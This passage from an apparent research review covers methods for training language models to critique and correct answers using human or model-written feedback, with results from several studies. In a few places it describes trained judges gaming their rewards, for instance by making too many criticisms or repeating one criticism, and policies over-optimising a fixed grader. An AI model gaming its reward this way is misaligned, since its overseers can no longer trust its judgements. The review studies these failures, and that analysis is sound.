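Amazon researchers came closer to testing the whole process in *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback* (Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024). Ten annotators spent about a month annotating answers to two sets of yes-or-no questions: 1,565 answers from StrategyQA, where each question requires several facts, and 796 from Sports Understanding, where each question is whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

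One StrategyQA question is whether the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive. The model correctly names Robin Williams but says he is still alive. The annotator corrects the answer, labels the mistake a factual error, and writes that Williams died in 2014. Any competent model could revise its answer after reading that sentence, but writing the sentence requires knowing that he died.

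The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on this data and tested it on about 200 new questions from each set. In the weighted vote, the model samples several answers, checks each for errors, and gives less weight to those it marks as wrong.

| Method | StrategyQA (%) | Sports Understanding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with four examples, no training | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| Answering directly, after training on all the feedback | 60.8 | 74.7 |
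| Weighted vote | 57.9 | 68.2 |
| Naming the type of error, then revising | 55.5 | 75.8 |

Fewer than 800 annotated answers improved the sports results by about 15 points, but twice as many did not improve the StrategyQA results. A likely reason is that the sports questions follow a pattern, such as whether a footballing term fits an ice hockey player, while each StrategyQA question needs different facts.

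Revision itself helped very little. Naming the error and revising scored 1.1 points higher on sports than answering directly after training on the same data, which is within the margin of error, and 5.4 points lower on StrategyQA.

The written descriptions of errors didn't help either. When Joshi and colleagues removed them from the training data, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.5% on sports and fell from 61.6% to 61.1% on StrategyQA. They conclude that the corrected answers were probably the valuable part.

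They also measured directly whether the model could detect errors, using 173 more StrategyQA answers, most of which were faulty. Before training, Llama 2 detected 9.7% of the faulty answers and accepted 92.0% of the sound ones. After training, it detected all of the faulty answers but accepted only 29.3% of the sound ones. The sum of these two rates was about 100 for the models that learned no judgement on BoolQ. Here it rose from 101.7 to 129.3, so the training did teach the model some judgement.

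The trained model was correct 89.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 85.7% it would have scored by calling every answer wrong. The test contained only about 25 sound answers, so the model's advantage comes from recognising roughly seven of them. Only 17.6% of the annotated StrategyQA answers were free of errors, and the model seems mainly to have learned that answers are usually wrong.

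Llama 2 gets about 60 in 100 StrategyQA questions right. If the same detection rates held for its own answers, it would flag all 40 wrong ones and about 42 of the 60 right ones, which would be a serious problem in use. The study doesn't establish that those rates would hold, because an older model, GPT-J, generated the StrategyQA answers that people annotated. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless describe the test as the model judging its own answers.

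### More recent critics

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines human critiques with cheaper data to train generative reward models, which read a question and two responses, write a critique and then choose the better response. With only two options, a model can choose correctly for bad reasons, and rewarding the correct choice then reinforces a bad critique. Human critiques offer a way to check the model's reasons.

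The method doesn't ask the model to copy the human critiques. A stronger model first turns each one into a list of key points. A second model learns from these lists to predict the key points for new pairs of responses, including pairs that no person has criticised. A third compares the reward model's critique with the list and counts the points it covers correctly (m), omits (u) or gets wrong (e). The score for the critique is

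critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67, because an error counts against the score twice as much as an omission. The reward model receives this bonus only if it also chooses the right response, however good its critique is.

Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 pairs of responses with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a label for the better response. On seven benchmarks, their method beat both training that rewarded only the right choice and earlier methods that turned human critiques into a reward. Human critiques can therefore help train a model to judge responses even when most of its training data has none. The result doesn't show how few critiques would be enough. Choosing between two responses is also easier than finding the flaw in one, because the better response often reveals what the other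 lacks, and the models judged responses that others had written, not their own.

Two studies of critics for single answers suggest that small training sets can help a lot, although neither varies the amount of human writing. In *DeepCritic* (2025), 4,500 carefully constructed critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score for judging solutions from 34.1 to 54.1 out of 100. Reinforcement learning on 14,200 automatically constructed examples then raised it to 63.5. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) used critiques that the model generated itself, which made a much larger training set practical. As the set grew to 170,000 examples, the F1 score for identifying errors rose from 37.8 to 45.1. The score rose fastest over the first 20,000 examples but kept rising after that. Model size made a bigger difference. After the same kind of training, a 7-billion-parameter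 version scored only 29.9, compared with 45.1 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

None of these studies varies the number of human critiques and measures how well a model finds errors in its own answers. A direct test would be to train the same model separately on, say, 100, 1,000 and 3,000 critiques of its own responses, making sure that enough of those responses are correct, and record how many right answers it keeps and how many wrong ones it fixes. At the $8 each quoted for Shepherd's critiques, the largest set would cost about $24,000, less than Scheurer and colleagues spent on their summaries in 2023.

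## Can a limited stock of human feedback be made to go further?

A developer can train a second model on the criticisms, corrections or ratings that people have provided, then use it to give feedback on the main model's answers that no one has reviewed. The judgement still comes from people, but each annotation influences many more training examples. The saving depends on how well the second model copies the annotators and whether it stays reliable as the main model changes during training.

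### Correcting replies that nobody corrected

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, using conversations between people and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2. People rated every reply good or bad. After a bad reply, they explained what was wrong in their next message, and in about a third of cases they also wrote a gold correction, the reply the bot should have given. Real users rarely give this much feedback, so the team hid the ratings and gold corrections for a random 80% of replies. That left 1,376 of the 6,601 gold corrections and all the written complaints.

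They trained a classifier to predict whether a reply was good, and a corrector to turn a bad reply and the complaint about it into the gold correction. In one example, someone asks how to make the best pizza and the bot describes a pizza trade fair in Las Vegas. After the complaint, the corrector recommends fresh ingredients but mistakenly calls fresh basil the best sauce.

Adding the bot's successful second attempts to the corrector's training data improved the corrector most. Its F1, which measures word overlap with the gold corrections on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 17.10 to 21.41 on the validation set. Training on all 6,601 gold corrections gave 23.39, so the second attempts closed about two thirds of the gap.

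However, the annotator had often helped before the bot's second attempt, by supplying a better search query or marking the relevant search results. When the annotator had written a gold correction, the system copied it into the conversation as the bot's next reply. Unless Shi and colleagues removed those copies, some of the hidden gold corrections reappeared as the bot's own replies. Leaving out the complaints lowered the corrector's F1 on the test set from 20.20 to 18.36. The method therefore reduces the need for gold corrections and ratings, but not for criticism.

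The corrector rewrote nearly 17,000 bad replies, about 12 for each gold correction, and the team trained the chatbot on the more promising rewrites. Crowdworkers rated 41.9% of its replies as good, compared with 33.2% for the original chatbot and 39.4% for one trained only on the 1,376 gold corrections. Also penalising bad replies during training raised the chatbot's share to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% that the best earlier method reached with all the labels. The chatbot's F1, which measures word overlap, was higher with 5% of the gold corrections than with 20%, so it is a less reliable guide than these ratings.

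### Rewarding a critique for matching a human one

More recent methods use stand-ins to grade critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained judges that read two responses, write a critique and choose the better response. In one example, a judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It chooses the correct one for its structure and calls both accurate, while the human critique says the other account contains historical errors. Training that rewards only the choice would reinforce the judge's critique.

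In the HelpSteer3 data, the team found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's came with a critique that didn't match the human one.

Human critiques also make model critiques easier to grade. The team labelled 49 model critiques by hand as sound or unsound. GPT-5 mini agreed with 24 of these labels when it assessed the critiques directly, and with 42 when it compared their main points with those in a human critique. The test was small, but the large difference suggests that a cheap model can do the grading when it has a human critique for reference.

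The reward for each judgement is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the judge chooses the wrong response
- 1 if it chooses the right response
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right response and its critique matches the human one

where λ sets the size of the bonus. A critique matches if its main points have an F1 above 0.5 when compared with the human critique's.

Most preference data comes without human critiques, so the team trained a model to predict this reward from the question, the two responses and the judge's critique. They trained it on 36,255 pairs of responses with human critiques and used it to predict the reward for another 127,807 pairs without them.

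The judge's critiques changed during training, and a stand-in trained only on early ones became less accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore updated the stand-in at each step on the judge's latest critiques of pairs that also had human critiques. In a smaller experiment, using the stand-in with half of HelpSteer3's critiques worked about as well as using the full set without it. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed was worse than giving no bonus, which they attribute to conflicting reward signals.

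On seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 52.1% before training, 61.6% after training on preference labels alone, and 63.4% with the critique bonus. The paper reports the last average as 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%, so the critiques added a modest 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

The judge made a bigger difference when the team used it to train a chatbot. On the newer Arena Hard, that chatbot's responses won 52.3% of comparisons against those of a chatbot trained with the labels-only judge, and lost 39.4%.

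### Turning critiques into criteria

EnGRICH, described earlier, keeps more of the detail in its 12,000 human critiques. One model, the list-writer, learns from these critiques which key points a judge's critique should cover.

When a pair has no human critique, the judge writes eight critiques of it, and the list-writer gets a higher reward if the critiques that led to the right choice score better against its list than those that led to the wrong one. When a human critique exists, the list also has to rank the judge's critiques in the same order as the human key points do.

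The lists also help when all eight critiques lead to the wrong choice. All eight then earn zero reward, so the judge can't learn from comparing them. The program returns one critique to the judge with each key point marked as covered, missing or wrong, but doesn't reveal which response is better. If the judge chooses correctly on its second attempt, the program trains it to produce that attempt without the marks.

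Li and colleagues compared several versions on two base models. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, six of which Wang and colleagues also used.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Preference labels only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH, no further training for the list-writer | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| EnGRICH, key points used only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.2 | 67.4 |
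| EnGRICH in full | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The full method beat training on labels alone by about three points on both models. When the judge received rewards and hints based on key points only for the 12,000 pairs with human-written critiques, Gemma did no better than with labels alone, and Qwen gained well under half as much as with the full method. So most of the benefit came from extending the human criteria to other data. As in the earlier study, the stand-in for human feedback needed continued training.

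The earlier method produced almost no improvement in this comparison. It had only a third as many human critiques as in the original study, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Still, the original improvement was small enough that it might disappear with a different base model or dataset.

Li and colleagues also trained with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. Benchmark scores and critique quality rose with the number of critiques, and even small sets produced gains. This suggests that a few thousand critiques can help train a judge if many more preference labels are available.

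### Collecting feedback during training

Another approach is to collect feedback in batches during training, when the stand-in starts to fail. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus models in place of human experts, so its results only estimate how much human feedback the approach could save.

Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment. In each case, a grader built from the same small model scored the outputs during RL. If training against a fixed grader goes on too long, the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall, which is called over-optimisation. The remedy is to pause training, have the expert criticise the model's latest outputs, update the grader and continue.

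Having the expert score every output produced the largest gain, raising the expert's scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. This took on the order of 100,000 samples. The table shows how much of this gain each cheaper method achieved.

| Task | How the grader learned from the expert | Share of gain kept | Reduction in expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Not at all, only prompted | 8% | – |
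| Stories | Scoring guides based on the feedback | Up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, smaller batches | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, larger batches | 100% | 3-fold |
| Plans | Not at all, only prompted | 39% | – |
| Plans | Scoring guides based on the feedback | About 35% | 30-fold |
| Plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10-fold |

Adding a scoring guide to the grader's prompt was the cheapest option, but for plans it did no better than a plain prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better but needed thousands of samples. With only a few samples, it reduced the story grader's agreement with the expert.

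The 50-fold reduction for stories corresponds to about 3,000 expert samples, so a 20-fold reduction would mean roughly 7,500. At $8 each, the price of a short summary critique, these would cost $60,000, and critiques of whole stories would probably cost more. Training would also have to pause while human experts wrote the critiques. The version with the smallest batches needed 1,500 new critiques at each update, which would take 1,250 hours of work at 50 minutes each, the median for the code reviews described earlier.

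Written feedback was much more useful than scores. A grader trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, although it had as many expert samples as the version that kept the full gain. A grader trained on written feedback without scores did as well as one trained on both. Part of the difference may be because the scores-only grader produced a number directly and couldn't reason about the story first. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

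### What self-correction would require

Two of these studies improve first answers and two train judges, but none trains a model to revise its own answers. The savings would apply to self-correction only if further conditions were met.

The human critiques would have to remain relevant as the model changes. In the judge studies they do, because the two responses in each pair stay fixed, so the same human critique can serve as the answer key however much the judge's critiques change. A self-correcting model also changes the answers being critiqued, so human critiques of its earlier answers are of little use for its current ones. Training only the critic, on a fixed set of answers, would avoid this, but the critic would then have to generalise to new answers. Otherwise, developers would need to keep collecting feedback, as Ye and Benton did.

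The stand-in would also need to recognise when an answer needs no changes, which a judge choosing between two responses never has to do. This would take examples of sound answers as well as flawed ones, as in the BoolQ experiment.

Critiques of single answers would also need an independent check. Both judge methods give a critique no credit when the judge makes the wrong choice. When Wang and colleagues removed this rule, the average score fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the judge's critiques stopped improving later in training. For a single answer, the equivalent would be a label for whether the answer is right or the revision improved it. Such labels are cheap for mathematics, but for essays they might require another round of human comparisons.

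Finally, better critiques would have to lead to better revisions by the same model. Wang and colleagues had their judge select and criticise two of a small model's responses, then asked the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new response using only the critique. The new responses scored 68.4% on mathematics and 87.2% on coding with the judge trained on human critiques, compared with 67.0% and 82.3% with the labels-only judge. The coding gain amounts to eight problems out of 164. But keeping the best of eight responses, as chosen by the judge trained on human critiques, had already scored 67.6% and 86.0%, so revision by a much stronger model added only about a point on each test.

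Li and colleagues ran a closer test, in which Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3 14B edited their own answers using critiques from a smaller trained judge. EnGRICH's judge produced larger improvements than the other trained judges. But it also chose which two of eight answers to edit, and Li and colleagues compared the results with a single direct answer rather than the best of the eight, so some of the improvement may come from better selection.

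### Flaws that annotators miss

A model trained on human critiques to stand in for annotators learns which flaws people mention, so it may also miss the flaws they overlook. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, unaided labellers missed most of the planted flaws. The model can repeat an oversight across more than 100,000 training examples, rather than the single example affected by an oversight in one human critique.

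Not every oversight will spread this way. If some annotators notice a kind of error and others miss it, the stand-in can learn from those who noticed and reward critiques that mention it. The greater danger is a kind of error that almost everyone overlooks, because the stand-in then won't learn from the data to reward critiques that find it.

The scoring rule can make this worse. Suppose a human critique makes one main point, and the judge makes the same point and adds two real flaws that the annotator missed. Only one of the judge's three points matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5, so the judge would have received it only by leaving out at least one of the real flaws it found.

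EnGRICH avoids this penalty by counting only the points on its list. It doesn't penalize additional true criticisms, but it doesn't penalize false ones either, as long as the judge still chooses the right response. That may be acceptable for a judge, but any false criticism could lead a self-correcting model to spoil a correct answer.

Stand-ins for human annotators also have weaknesses that the annotators don't share. When Wang and colleagues scored critiques only by how many of the human points they covered, the judge learned to make too many criticisms. With the F1 rule, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so the team had to add a check for repetition.

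Comparing a judge's critiques with more human critiques won't reveal blind spots that the judge shares with people. Benchmarks with answers that a program can check are more independent, and EnGRICH's scores improved on RewardBench 2, which includes mathematics and factual questions. But those scores only show whether the judge chose correctly, so they don't show whether it found flaws that people overlook. Li and colleagues warn that the learned criteria may reflect biases in the human feedback, and Wang and colleagues warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit people from other regions or cultures. Neither team measured how often its substitute for human feedback repeats annotators' oversights. Researchers could test this by planting flaws, because they would know about the errors even if the annotators had missed them.

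## Can feedback written by models replace human feedback?

A developer can train a model on feedback written by a stronger model instead of training it to imitate human annotators. This is cheap and often works, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

### Learning from a stronger critic

Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023) reported in *SelFee* that their chatbot, trained on 178,000 examples from ChatGPT, outperformed several others built on LLaMA. But according to the survey by Kamoi and colleagues, ChatGPT also wrote the first answers in the training data, so SelFee may have improved mainly by learning to answer like ChatGPT. Volcano, the image model, relied less on its teacher model. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the feedback in its training data, but the revisions Volcano learned to produce were reference answers.

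*Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher and needed far fewer examples. In its method, Self-Refinement Tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of the chatbot Tulu 2 answered 25,000 requests. GPT-4 Turbo listed the weaknesses of each answer, suggested improvements, scored it out of 10 and rewrote it. About 22,000 examples passed a quality filter, and three sizes of Tulu 2 learned from them to produce an answer, then feedback, then a rewrite. In a second stage, each model criticised and rewrote its own answers to new requests, then trained on 63,000 pairs of first answers and rewrites to prefer the rewrites.

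The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval.

| Training | 13 billion parameters (%) | 70 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, no further training | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Tulu 2 trained on 64,000 preference examples | 11.1 | 16.5 |
| 22,000 examples from GPT-4 Turbo | 12.6 | 20.2 |
| The same, then its own feedback | 15.9 | 25.8 |

These figures compare Tulu 2's first answers with the trained models' revised ones, so they overstate how much revision adds. A separate test comparing the 13-billion-parameter models with the weaker GPT-3.5 is more informative. Tulu 2 won 78.9% of comparisons, a version trained only on GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites won 84.2%, and one trained on both the rewrites and feedback won 88.7%. Slightly more than half of the gain came from training on better answers.

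Hu and colleagues also compared one rewrite with the best of 16 first answers, as chosen by the model itself. GPT-4 preferred the rewrite 55.4% of the time for the smallest model and 61.7% for the largest. This is a much better result for revision than OpenAI's in 2022, but the training may have handicapped the first answers. The loss was

loss = −log p(y₀, f\*, y\* | x)

so it rewarded the model for reproducing the flawed first answer y₀ as well as the feedback and the rewrite. OpenAI's 2022 team had masked flawed answers to avoid this. All the first answers came from the 7-billion-parameter model, so the 70-billion-parameter model practised writing a much smaller model's drafts. If its own first answers got worse, choosing among 16 of them would be a weak alternative to rewriting. Testing the first answers before and after training would show whether this happened.

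### A critic that learned to say "no error"

In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024), Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to train small Llama models to correct summaries that contradict their source. Their method, detect-critique-refine, divides the work among three models. MiniCheck, an existing model, checks each summary sentence against the source. For each sentence that fails, a critic model quotes the faulty phrase, explains the error and suggests a fix. A refinement model then edits the summary. The training set had 2,416 summaries, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on only the roughly 1,250 that contained errors.

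With fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, the system improved 17% of summaries of interview transcripts and made 1% worse, according to a GPT-4 judge. Direct refinement improved 11%. Many of the summaries had no errors to fix.

Without the checker, the critic had to find the errors itself, and the system improved 1% of the summaries. Wadhwa and colleagues had trained this critic on equal numbers of sound and faulty sentences, with "no error" as the target for the sound ones. It learned to give that answer almost every time, probably because half of its examples had that same short target. It identified 1% of the errors that human annotators had described in the test summaries. A critic built on the same model identified 58% when the checker chose the sentences. Including sound examples in the training data, which worked on BoolQ, is evidently not always enough to teach a model when to leave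 an answer unchanged.

The checker also limits what a good critic can find. GPT-4 identified 76% of the errors when it read every sentence, but 61% when it read only the sentences the checker had flagged.

General feedback was a poor substitute for task-specific feedback. When the larger SelFee model criticised the interview summaries and an untrained Llama 3 edited them, 12% improved and 31% got worse. With the critic trained on GPT-4's feedback, 16% improved and 2% got worse. But Llama 3 did almost as well when it criticised the summaries itself, without training. Training the critic made a clear difference only on a second set of summaries, where it raised the share that improved from 8% to 18%.

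### Learning to criticise as a way of learning to answer

Training on feedback can also improve a model that never revises its answers. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, collected 50,000 answers to questions from educational websites and had GPT-4o criticise them. GPT-4o judged 56% of the answers correct. The researchers then trained three 7-billion-parameter models on the critiques, using only the feedback loss. At test time, the models answered new questions directly.

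The table gives one model's average score on six mathematics tests after different kinds of training.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| The original answers | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o mini | 52.0 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on GPT-4o's own answers by 6.7 points, although about 20% of the 50 critiques that Wang and colleagues inspected contained mistakes. Longer training texts don't explain the difference, because training on shorter critiques still gave 55.2%. A likely reason is that a model has to work through the problem to predict whether an answer is right and where it goes wrong.

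This gain appears entirely in the first answer, so it differs from self-correction. Wang and colleagues also had the trained model check its own work, either in the same response or in a separate step that allowed up to eight attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct answers scored 78.8%, while the two kinds of self-checking scored 77.2% and 77.9% at the same level of sampling randomness. Self-checking also scored lower on MATH at the two higher levels they tried.

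One problem is to count the ways to pair a bowl with a glass, given four of each. The model's critiques accepted its answer of 1 but rejected its correct answer of 16, even though the second critique confirmed the calculation.

Training on fifty thousand critiques, more than half of them of answers judged correct, didn't make the model a reliable critic of its own answers. The experiment doesn't fully test training on reference feedback, because the model never practised revising and the critiques covered other models' answers. But the training improved the model's first answers, and a fair comparison has to start from those, which makes self-correction harder to demonstrate.

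### The strongest model has no teacher

Most of the gains above depended on a more capable teacher. The objection that Kamoi and colleagues raise to relying on one has three steps:

1. When researchers train on a stronger model's feedback, that model is standing in for human annotators.
2. The strongest model has no stronger model to play this part.
3. Training the strongest model in this way therefore requires human feedback on a large scale.

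How well a model can replace human annotators depends on the task and the model. In the 2023 code study, human feedback helped far more than InstructGPT's, though Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved. A year later, GPT-4 detected 76% of the errors in summaries, which is consistent with that expectation. In 2025, KAIST researchers described a small summarisation model trained on model-written feedback. Human judges preferred its summaries to those of a Llama 3 model about ten times its size. So model feedback can be very useful, but human feedback might have worked as well or better.

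Models may be able to replace human feedback on simple preferences before they can replace detailed human criticism, judging by two 2026 comparisons described earlier. Banerjee and colleagues found that, for the same money, model labels were at least as good as human ones for choosing the better of two responses. But GPT-5 mini graded critiques far more accurately when it could consult a critique written by a human.

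The second step is true by definition, but a useful teacher doesn't have to be stronger at everything. After training on GPT-4o's critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 67.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, where GPT-4o scored 47.5%. On AIME24, a harder set of 30 problems, it scored 20.0% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. These tests are small, and the student already had extensive mathematical training, but the results show that a student can outperform the model that criticised its training examples. The teacher can also be a specialist, like the checker in detect-critique-refine, a small model that performs about as well as GPT-4 at checking.

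A model can learn from its own feedback, as in the second stage of Self-Refinement Tuning. This stage raised the largest model's AlpacaEval score by 5.6 points but lowered the smallest model's average across four benchmarks by one point. The smallest model's scores also agreed with human preferences less often, falling from 74.4% of the time after the first stage to 68.2% after the second. The largest model's agreement barely changed, so self-feedback can improve a model's answers without improving its ability to judge them.

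A developer could also use feedback from a large unreleased model to train a smaller public one. That helps the public model, but the large one still has no stronger model to provide feedback for its own training.

### Rating critiques instead of writing them

Even if the strongest model needs people, they don't necessarily have to write the feedback it imitates. McAleese and colleagues trained a code critic called CriticGPT from the same starting model as ChatGPT, so it had no stronger model to copy. Contractors supplied the training signal in a different way:

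1. A contractor took a program written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug and described it as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor compared three model critiques of the altered program with a fourth made from their own description. They rated whether each critique found the bug, missed anything serious, quibbled over trivia or invented a problem, and how good it was overall.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
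4. RL trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

People still wrote bug descriptions in the first step, but describing a bug they had just planted is much easier than finding an unknown one. They also wrote relatively few, about 7,300 if the dataset's total length is divided by the average length of a human critique, alongside roughly 22,000 model critiques of the same programs. At 50 minutes per task, the median for the code reviews described earlier, the contractors' work would take about 6,100 hours, compared with 83,000 hours for writing 100,000 long critiques.

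On programs with planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match its performance on planted bugs.

The trained critic also found problems outside programming. It wrote one critique of each of many ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless, and people reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these, they found that the critique identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second annotator rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The critic was therefore good at choosing answers worth rechecking, although about three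 quarters of its complaints didn't reveal a serious problem.

Rating critiques can still be hard when there is no known bug to look for, and contractors in that position often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered programs performed much worse, on natural errors as well as planted ones. Raters can check a critique against a planted bug, so this method needs people who can create convincing mistakes as well as people who can judge criticism.

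The mistakes people choose to plant also affect what the critic learns. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were uncommon among the planted bugs. Human blind spots can also enter the training data this way, even when people write none of the critiques.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In one example, a function is supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly flags that checking whether a path starts with that name is unsafe, because another folder's name could begin the same way. It also flags that the function opens files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else.

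The team could adjust this trade-off when generating critiques. The system wrote 28 candidates for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much the system favours longer critiques. A higher λ finds more real problems but also produces more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and included fewer false or trivial complaints. Raters preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones in 60.4% of comparisons on natural bugs.

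McAleese and colleagues didn't use the critiques to revise the programs, so they didn't test whether false complaints would lead a model to break working code. Their results weaken the claim that people must write feedback on a large scale, but don't show that their critic lets a model correct itself.

The critic was also less useful on difficult problems. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. For problems like these, the developer already has a test suite that identifies the correct solution, so it doesn't need people or a critic to do so.

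### When the answer rests on expert judgement

In most of the successful examples above, a criticism could be checked against something besides opinion, such as a source document, a mathematical solution or a planted bug. Much expert work can't be checked this way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on one such task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which an experienced researcher was confident in their scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

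Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, the best result of any model tested in August 2026. The other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the researcher's choices 77% of the time. The test used 92 pairs of proposals, which gives each model's score a margin of error of about ten points, roughly the same as Fable 5's lead over guessing.

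Claude Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question. The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models did so anyway, which explains part of their failure. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. When the team removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, so a better prompt might close some of the gap with researchers.

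The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the benchmark contains only cases where agreement was likely. When researchers scored proposals on their own, they agreed with one another about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence after discussing their differences with a partner. Some differences were real disputes about which techniques would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

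Feedback of this quality takes a lot of expert time. Four researchers assessed the proposals for 45 questions. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and another 60 in discussion. That comes to about 90 hours for 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair, and the result is only a choice between two proposals, not a written critique.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which gives the objection some support, but the other models didn't improve consistently.

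A model that chooses badly between two proposals might still notice a real flaw in one of them, but it is hard to know which of its criticisms to use for training. For code, a developer can discard bad feedback by testing the revised program. For research proposals, the filter would have to be another model, which may do little better than guessing, or several experts with time to discuss the proposal.

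## Can a model learn to correct itself without any written feedback?

If a maths problem has an answer key or a program has a test suite, a computer can check whether a revision improved on the first answer. The losses for imitating human feedback don't use that information, so several groups have trained models on the models' own attempts, using an automatic score instead of written criticism.

### Pairing worse answers with better ones

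Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, call their method self-corrective learning. A generator writes the first answer and a separate corrector rewrites it. Only the corrector trains:

1. The generator writes several answers to each question.
2. A program scores them. In maths, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. The program pairs answers to the same question so that the second has a higher score than the first.
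4. The corrector learns to write the better answer y′ from the question x and the worse answer y, with the loss −log p(y′ | x, y).
5. The corrector rewrites answers from the pool, its rewrites join the pool, and the process repeats from step 2.

The loss is the one for direct refinement, but a program chooses the target instead of a person. Some pairs come up in training more often than others:

probability of a pair ∝ exp(α × (v(y′) − v(y)) + β × s(y, y′))

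where v is the score, s measures how similar the two answers are, and α and β set how much each matters. In maths every pair improves by exactly 1, so similarity alone decides which right answer a wrong one gets. This favours small repairs over fresh solutions. In one example, the generator's program works out how long a woman spends grooming her dogs in a month but gives the answer in minutes, and the corrector adds a line that divides by 60.

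When copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo filled both roles, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.6% to 21.3%. A single fine-tuned GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, about the size of the two copies together, scored 18.8%, so much of the gain may come from having a second model.

The training pairs in maths never start from a right answer, and the corrector made some right answers wrong. When Welleck and colleagues applied it only to wrong answers, which requires the answer key, the score was 24.2%. This is three points higher than when it was applied to every answer, which means that it spoiled about a third of the generator's right answers. A weak generator loses little this way because it has few right answers. For a version of GPT-3 that already scored 36.8%, the paper reports only the result of correcting answers known to be wrong, which was 45.0%. Spoiling a third of GPT-3's right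 answers would have lowered the score by about 12 points, more than the 8 points the corrector gained.

Written feedback still helped on a mixed set of arithmetic problems, where adding a language model's hints raised accuracy from 74.3% to 81.8%, although the model that wrote them had access to the correct solution.

### Why models learned to leave their answers alone

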